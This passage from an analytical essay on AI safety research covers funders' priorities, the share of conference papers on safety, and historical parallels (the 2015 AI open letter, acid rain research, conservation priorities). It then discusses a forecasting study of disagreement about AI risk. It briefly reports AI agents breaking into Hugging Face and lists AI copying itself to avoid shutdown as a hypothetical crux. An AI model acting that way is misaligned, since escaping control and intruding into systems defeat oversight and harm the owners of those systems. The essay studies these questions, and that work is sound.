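None of these funders published a ranking of AI hazards. The Alignment Project did not need one because it accepted only research on misaligned AI systems. Research on discrimination, for example, was not eligible, so reviewers did not have to decide whether misalignment is worse. They compared proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely usefulness and the quality of the team.

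Funders choose between hazards earlier, when they decide which programmes to create and how large to make them. The 20 British resilience grants were worth at most £4 million in total, about a seventh of the Alignment Project's budget. This doesn't mean that UK AISI considers misalignment seven times as important, because the resilience grants were seed money and much of the Alignment Project's budget came from partners who might not have paid for anything else. Still, these decisions divided money between hazards, and no group of experts had to agree on the division.

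Funders also departed from the experts' ratings. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received an Alignment Project grant to make the training of AI models more predictable, using a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The theory of how neural networks learn came last in the IAPS survey, so a funder that relied on the survey would probably have chosen a different project. But the survey had so few raters that a low rating is a poor reason to reject a particular project, and UK AISI may have been right to fund this one.

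No programme in the table is mainly about open-weight models, child safety or users' mental health, all of which the 2026 edition emphasises. Individual grants may cover these topics. Funders have also had only a few months to respond to that edition.

### The share of AI research that goes to safety

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* estimates the share of safety papers among 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers by subject. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The largest rise, from 1.5% to 4.2%, came between 2023 and 2024. Growth continued after the Consensus appeared, but it did not clearly speed up.

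The percentage depends on what counts as safety. The compilers put truthfulness, reliability and fairness in separate categories, although the Consensus includes truthfulness in safety and many researchers would include all three. An older estimate from Georgetown University put safety at 2% of AI research (Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*), but it covered a different set of papers, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth.

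A rising share of papers on safety doesn't contradict the claim in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Paper counts measure published research, while investment also pays for chips and data centres. The Consensus says that AI investment this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, but gives no matching figure for safety. If investment came to $400 billion, the Alignment Project's £27 million would be less than 0.01% of it. That comparison leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams, so it can't establish the overall ratio of safety spending to AI investment.

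The companies' own publications are an uncertain guide to that spending. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026), a blogger sorted titles from three companies' websites and found that the share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But the count treated a short blog post the same as a major paper, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company began to write more about its products.

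Conference papers also cover different topics from those that experts rated highest. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, a field whose practical value is questioned in the 2026 Consensus. Only 55 were about tests of dangerous capabilities and 53 about monitoring, although the IAPS respondents placed both near the top. Some of this gap comes from the sample, because conference proceedings leave out the company reports and preprints in which much evaluation work appears. The counts also combine all years since 2019, so they can't show whether the mix changed after the Consensus appeared.

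A funder that followed the Singapore Consensus closely would still reach only part of the field. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the compilers could obtain had an identifiable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, far more than any other philanthropic funder but only about 5% of the total. Most academics who write about AI safety seem to get their funding elsewhere, and nobody appears to have asked them whether the Consensus affected what they chose to study.

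## Has agreement on research postponed disputes before?

People had agreed on research while disagreeing about a danger long before the Singapore meetings. In the 1980s, the United States government studied acid rain for ten years while Congress argued over whether to limit the pollution behind it, and the study gave politicians a reason to put off a decision. Conservation scientists listed 100 research questions in 2008, and another group checked a decade later which of them had received attention. In 2015, thousands of people signed a letter calling for research on making AI beneficial, including some who now hold opposite views on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The letter doesn't seem to have delayed anything, but it didn't visibly help settle the signers' disagreement either.

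### The 2015 open letter on AI

Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a private conference on AI with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The conference produced a set of research priorities, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from CRASSH, another Cambridge research centre. The institute attached them to an open letter, which Galef announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter had more than 70 signatures that day, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total has since passed 11,000.

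The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial. It sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but names no specific danger. It has a wider scope than the Singapore Consensus, since it includes economics, law and philosophy as well as computer security and formal methods.

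Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, both signed the letter. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and the three founders of DeepMind. Bengio later helped to plan the Singapore Consensus with two other signatories, Tegmark and Stuart Russell. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in the same month as the letter, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

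The signatories' views have since diverged widely. Hinton and Bengio now want international oversight of some AI systems, while LeCun blames recent incidents on bad engineering. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another signatory, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute itself has gone well beyond calling for research. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

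The letter did not postpone this dispute. The signatories went on arguing in public, and no government was waiting for the research before deciding on a law. But the list of signatories turned out to be a poor predictor of what they would later want governments to do.

The Singapore Consensus appeared in different circumstances. In 2015 nobody could run an uplift study on biological weapons, because no AI system could give a novice useful advice about them. Governments are now writing rules for models that hundreds of millions of people use, so officials who dislike a rule could cite unfinished research as a reason to wait, as American politicians could with acid rain.

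### Ten years of research on acid rain

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. These turn into acids in the air and fall with rain and snow, sometimes hundreds of miles away, so the states with damaged lakes were often not the ones that would have to pay for cleaner power stations. In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study the causes and effects of acid rain.

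NAPAP took ten years and cost $500 million, according to *No Pap* (1990), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. That is more than ten times what the UK's Alignment Project has raised, even before adjusting for inflation. The results disappointed both sides. Industry had denied responsibility, but the researchers found that its emissions caused most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States. Some environmentalists had described a disaster, but only 4% of the lakes in the sample were acidic, and the researchers found no evidence of harm to crops.

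Reason took the 4% to mean that acid rain wasn't much of a problem. That is a judgement about how many damaged lakes are too many, which a survey of lakes can't settle. Someone who made a living from fishing in one of the acidic lakes could accept the figure and still think acid rain was a serious problem.

*Acid Rain Controls*, a chapter in a legal text, says that legislation on acid rain waited during the 1980s for the ten-year study to finish. Meanwhile, environmental groups and the worst-affected states tried and failed to force action through the courts. Poor management made the wait longer. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the first assessment was late because managers had underestimated the time and staff needed to review and approve it. NAPAP had also cut back its work on economic effects, so when the research ended, legislators still lacked good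 estimates of the costs and benefits of different controls.

The NAPAP study may have been more an excuse for the delay than its cause. Labour unions feared that controls would lead to job losses, which divided politicians who might otherwise have supported controls, and the Reagan administration opposed new controls for most of the 1980s. Congress might have waited just as long without NAPAP, though opponents of a law would have needed another argument.

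Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments, the part on acid rain, became law in November 1990. It was meant to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by roughly half, and it let power companies trade permits to pollute. The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP, 2010) later wrote that research in the 1980s, its own and other people's, "culminated in" Title IV. This is only partly convincing, because President George H. W. Bush proposed the cuts in 1989 and both houses of Congress had passed a version by the end of May 1990, but NAPAP didn't publish the final version of its main assessment until 1991. Earlier results had traced much of the pollution to power stations, which probably helped Congress decide whom to regulate, but how deep the cuts should be was a political choice.

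Kulp, who had directed NAPAP's research, seems to have thought that Congress was going too fast. While the bills were still under debate, he wrote in *Acid Rain* that they were a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars. So the same research could support a former director's doubts about the law and, 20 years later, the programme's claim to have led to it.

Some of the most useful evidence arrived only after Congress had acted. The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* reports that power stations cut their emissions by far more than the law required, at a fraction of the predicted cost. A later report by the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program lists harm to public health among the established effects of these pollutants. Waiting would not have revealed the true cost of the permit market, because companies discovered cheap ways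 to cut emissions once they had to. Waiting also meant more pollution. The bills aimed to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10 million tons a year, so each year of delay in reaching that target added roughly another 10 million tons.

Most of the differences between AI and acid rain make a long wait harder to defend. Sulphur dioxide was the same substance in 1990 as in 1980, so the early measurements were still useful a decade later. A ten-year study of today's AI models would end long after companies had replaced them. Acid lakes can also recover, at least partly, whereas nobody could reverse a catastrophe that killed millions of people. On the other hand, the American government could solve much of its own acid rain problem by regulating the country's power stations. It can't do the same for AI models that companies build elsewhere, so some of the delay in regulating AI would have happened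 even if scientists had answered every question.

### The 100 conservation questions

A group led by William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, wanted to direct academics towards what people working in conservation needed to know. *100 Questions to Conserve Global Biodiversity* describes how 761 conservationists and 12 academics came up with 2,291 questions, which a panel then cut to 100.

Fixing the number of questions in advance made this agreement more demanding than an open-ended list. The panel kept about one question in 23, so almost every question it kept meant that somebody gave up another. The Singapore Consensus had no such limit. But the conservation panel did not rank its 100 questions, so a funder with money for only ten still had to choose among them.

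For nearly a decade, nobody published an assessment of whether researchers had worked on the questions. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues then scored each question for relevance and research effort in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. They considered a question highly relevant if answering it would do the most for conservation worldwide, and judged this partly with a questionnaire. They measured effort by counting the review articles that dealt with the question.

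Research effort did not closely follow relevance. Jucker and colleagues found that few reviews had covered some of the questions people considered highly relevant. Most of these concerned freshwater ecosystems, how social structures affect people's treatment of their environment, and whether conservation measures work. Counting reviews measures effort only roughly, because scientists may run many studies on a question before anyone reviews them. The assessment also can't show what would have happened without the list, which may have led scientists to study some questions they would otherwise have ignored.

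Still, the gaps in research on social structures and on whether measures work in practice are close to what Lazar and Nelson found missing from AI safety. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes the question of why companies fail to apply safeguards they already have. If conservation is a guide, listing such a topic won't be enough to get it studied, because researchers also need grants and journals that reward the work.

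The comparison is limited because the people who proposed the conservation questions broadly wanted the same thing, and no government was waiting for their answers before deciding on a particular law. The list is therefore better evidence of what happens to an agenda after publication than of whether an agenda postpones a dispute. Conservation questions also stay relevant longer than AI safety questions. The contributors in Singapore revised their list after a year, and a check on the 2025 version after ten years would show that some of its topics concerned models nobody used any more.

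### Can more research make a dispute worse?

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, thinks that research often makes political arguments worse instead of settling them. His reasoning in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) starts from the fact that nature is complicated enough for every side to find sound evidence. On climate change, nuclear waste or genetically modified food, each side can pick well-established facts that fit its interests and values without lying or misreading a study.

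Scientists' training adds to the problem because it shapes what they look for. A plant geneticist may judge a modified crop by what the new gene does inside the plant, while an ecologist may ask what happens when the plant spreads. The choice of which expert to consult therefore partly determines the answer. Sarewitz concludes that much of what people call scientific uncertainty is a failure of several good bodies of knowledge to fit together. More research adds to each body of knowledge but may not make them fit together any better.

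His opening example is the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million, fewer than the number of unclear ballots. Experts could have studied voting machines and half-punched ballots for years, but each campaign would still have preferred the counting rule that favoured its own candidate. The courts ended the dispute, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the courts' authority.

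Something similar could easily happen with AI tests. Singapore and South Korea got very different results when they tested the same models for data leaks, so a company that wanted to release one of them and a campaigner who opposed the release could each cite a competent government laboratory. More tests would give them more results to choose from, unless they agreed beforehand which test to accept.

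The argument that research makes disputes worse is stronger than the evidence for it. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), an article in Slate, points out that after 20 years and $25 billion of American government research, the political fight over climate change was more bitter than ever. But governments had also begun to consider expensive limits on fossil fuels during those years, which would have made the fight more bitter even without any research, though the limits probably wouldn't have come up for debate without it. Acid rain counts partly against Sarewitz, because Congress passed a law in the same year that NAPAP reported findings both sides disliked.

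*Communicating Science Effectively*, a report by the US National Academies, takes a more moderate view, attributing some public controversies to inconclusive science and others to findings that conflict with what people believe or value. Disputes about AI include both kinds, as the choice of risk thresholds shows.

Sarewitz wants people to argue openly about the values that a scientific dispute conceals, not to do less science, since the controversy exists only because their values and interests conflict. For a research agenda, this would mean recording what each signatory would want done for each possible result. The Singapore Consensus did the reverse by keeping policy out of scope.

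### Does waiting let the evidence settle it?

The opposite view is that people should study a problem until the facts are clear and then decide. Research on acid rain gives this view some support. By 1990, researchers had found no sign of the crop damage that some people feared, so legislators who waited did learn something. But they could have learned it without waiting, as a simple example shows.

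Suppose a rule would cost $4 billion a year, and experts think it equally likely to prevent $10 billion or $1 billion of harm a year. A one-year study will show which figure is right. The average benefit is $5.5 billion a year, so on present knowledge the rule is worth a net $1.5 billion a year. The net gain is $6 billion a year if the rule prevents the larger harm, but there is a net loss of $3 billion a year if it prevents the smaller one.

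| Choice | Average net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and never review it | $15 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt it only if the harm is large | $27 billion |
| Adopt it now and repeal it after a year if the harm is small | $28.5 billion |

The study nearly doubles the benefit, but the best choice is to act while it is under way, provided that the government can repeal the rule. Waiting is better if repeal is impossible, or if the rule costs more than it is likely to save. A rule that costs $6 billion a year would lose half a billion on average in the first year. All of this assumes that the study ends on time. If it takes ten years, waiting produces no benefit in that period.

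People who disagree about AI risk will put different numbers in the example. Someone who thinks a rule would give a rival country a permanent advantage will doubt that a government can undo the damage, while someone who fears a catastrophe will have the same doubt about a year without the rule. They disagree about which mistake is harder to reverse, and a study of the size of the harm would not help much with that.

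### A study of people with opposite views on AI risk

If evidence is to settle the dispute over AI catastrophe, the people in it should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether they could. In a 2022 tournament, it had asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, to estimate the risk from several threats to humanity and persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in four months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

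Critics replied that the two groups had not engaged with each other properly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore made a smaller, more intensive attempt, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

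Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met one to one by video every fortnight. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, members of each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the growing political response to AI rather than to anything a sceptic had told them.

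The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates if they happened, mostly by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues drew on about 250 suggestions to write 33 quick questions and four that called for longer thought. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how worried they would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers for five of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate: if it happens / if not |
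|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Progress in technologies that could kill everyone | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Government requires tests before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

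The first event in the table was one of the best cruxes. Learning whether it happened would, on average, narrow the gap between the typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If evaluators found these abilities, the sceptics' very small estimate would rise tenfold but still be small.

Even people who aren't stubborn can converge this slowly. Someone's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If they expected the evidence to prove the other side right, they would already have changed their mind. A person at 25% might see a 20% chance of good news that would bring them down to 6.2%, but they must then expect to rise to 29.7% without it, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A sceptic at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above.

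The expected change in a forecast can therefore be small even if a real surprise would change it a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about several unlikely events all occurring, which could matter more than any one of them. Less encouragingly, other people's opinions moved participants more than most events did. If respected alignment researchers changed their minds, apparently towards less worry, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%. The sceptics would respond most to other superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people would treat such a change as a sign of important new information. That is reasonable, but it means each side would be waiting for its own experts to change their minds.

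The results give research agendas some support. Both groups considered tests for dangerous abilities informative, as did the IAPS respondents and the Singapore contributors. Beyond those tests, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and real cases of AI systems seeking power. Much of the research that would reassure or alarm one group would not change the other's views.

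The two groups were closer on some questions that matter to policymakers. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Several sceptics also thought their own low estimates were alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone who thinks this way doesn't need to agree on the estimates before agreeing on what to do. Neither group was asked which policies it would support, so we don't know how many participants share this view.

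The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how experts in general would respond to evidence. They were also all willing to spend weeks on the argument. A wider group might include more people with weak opinions, who would be easier to persuade.

### What has happened since

Some of the evidence is now available. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published a check on the tournament's short-term forecasts in September 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a second-hand account, reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress and that the superforecasters had given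 a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

These results favour the experts, whose predicted date was less wrong, but they need not change anyone's view of how likely catastrophe is. Progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux in the 2023 study. The median sceptic gave catastrophe the same 0.12% probability whether or not AI became much better at coding, and already thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics doubted that such systems would want to kill everyone or be able to.

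In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is closer to what the sceptics said would shift their views, since it was a real event rather than a theory. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up asking the same 22 people about it. Rosenberg and colleagues had warned that participants might interpret such an event according to what they already believed, with one side seeing a real attempt to escape control and the other a technicality. The split between LeCun and his fellow signatories over the year's incidents fits that warning quite well.

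Most of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* will have answers in 2030. The paper leaves open how far people should trust whichever group does better by then, because a group that is right about AI in 2030 could still be wrong about 2100.
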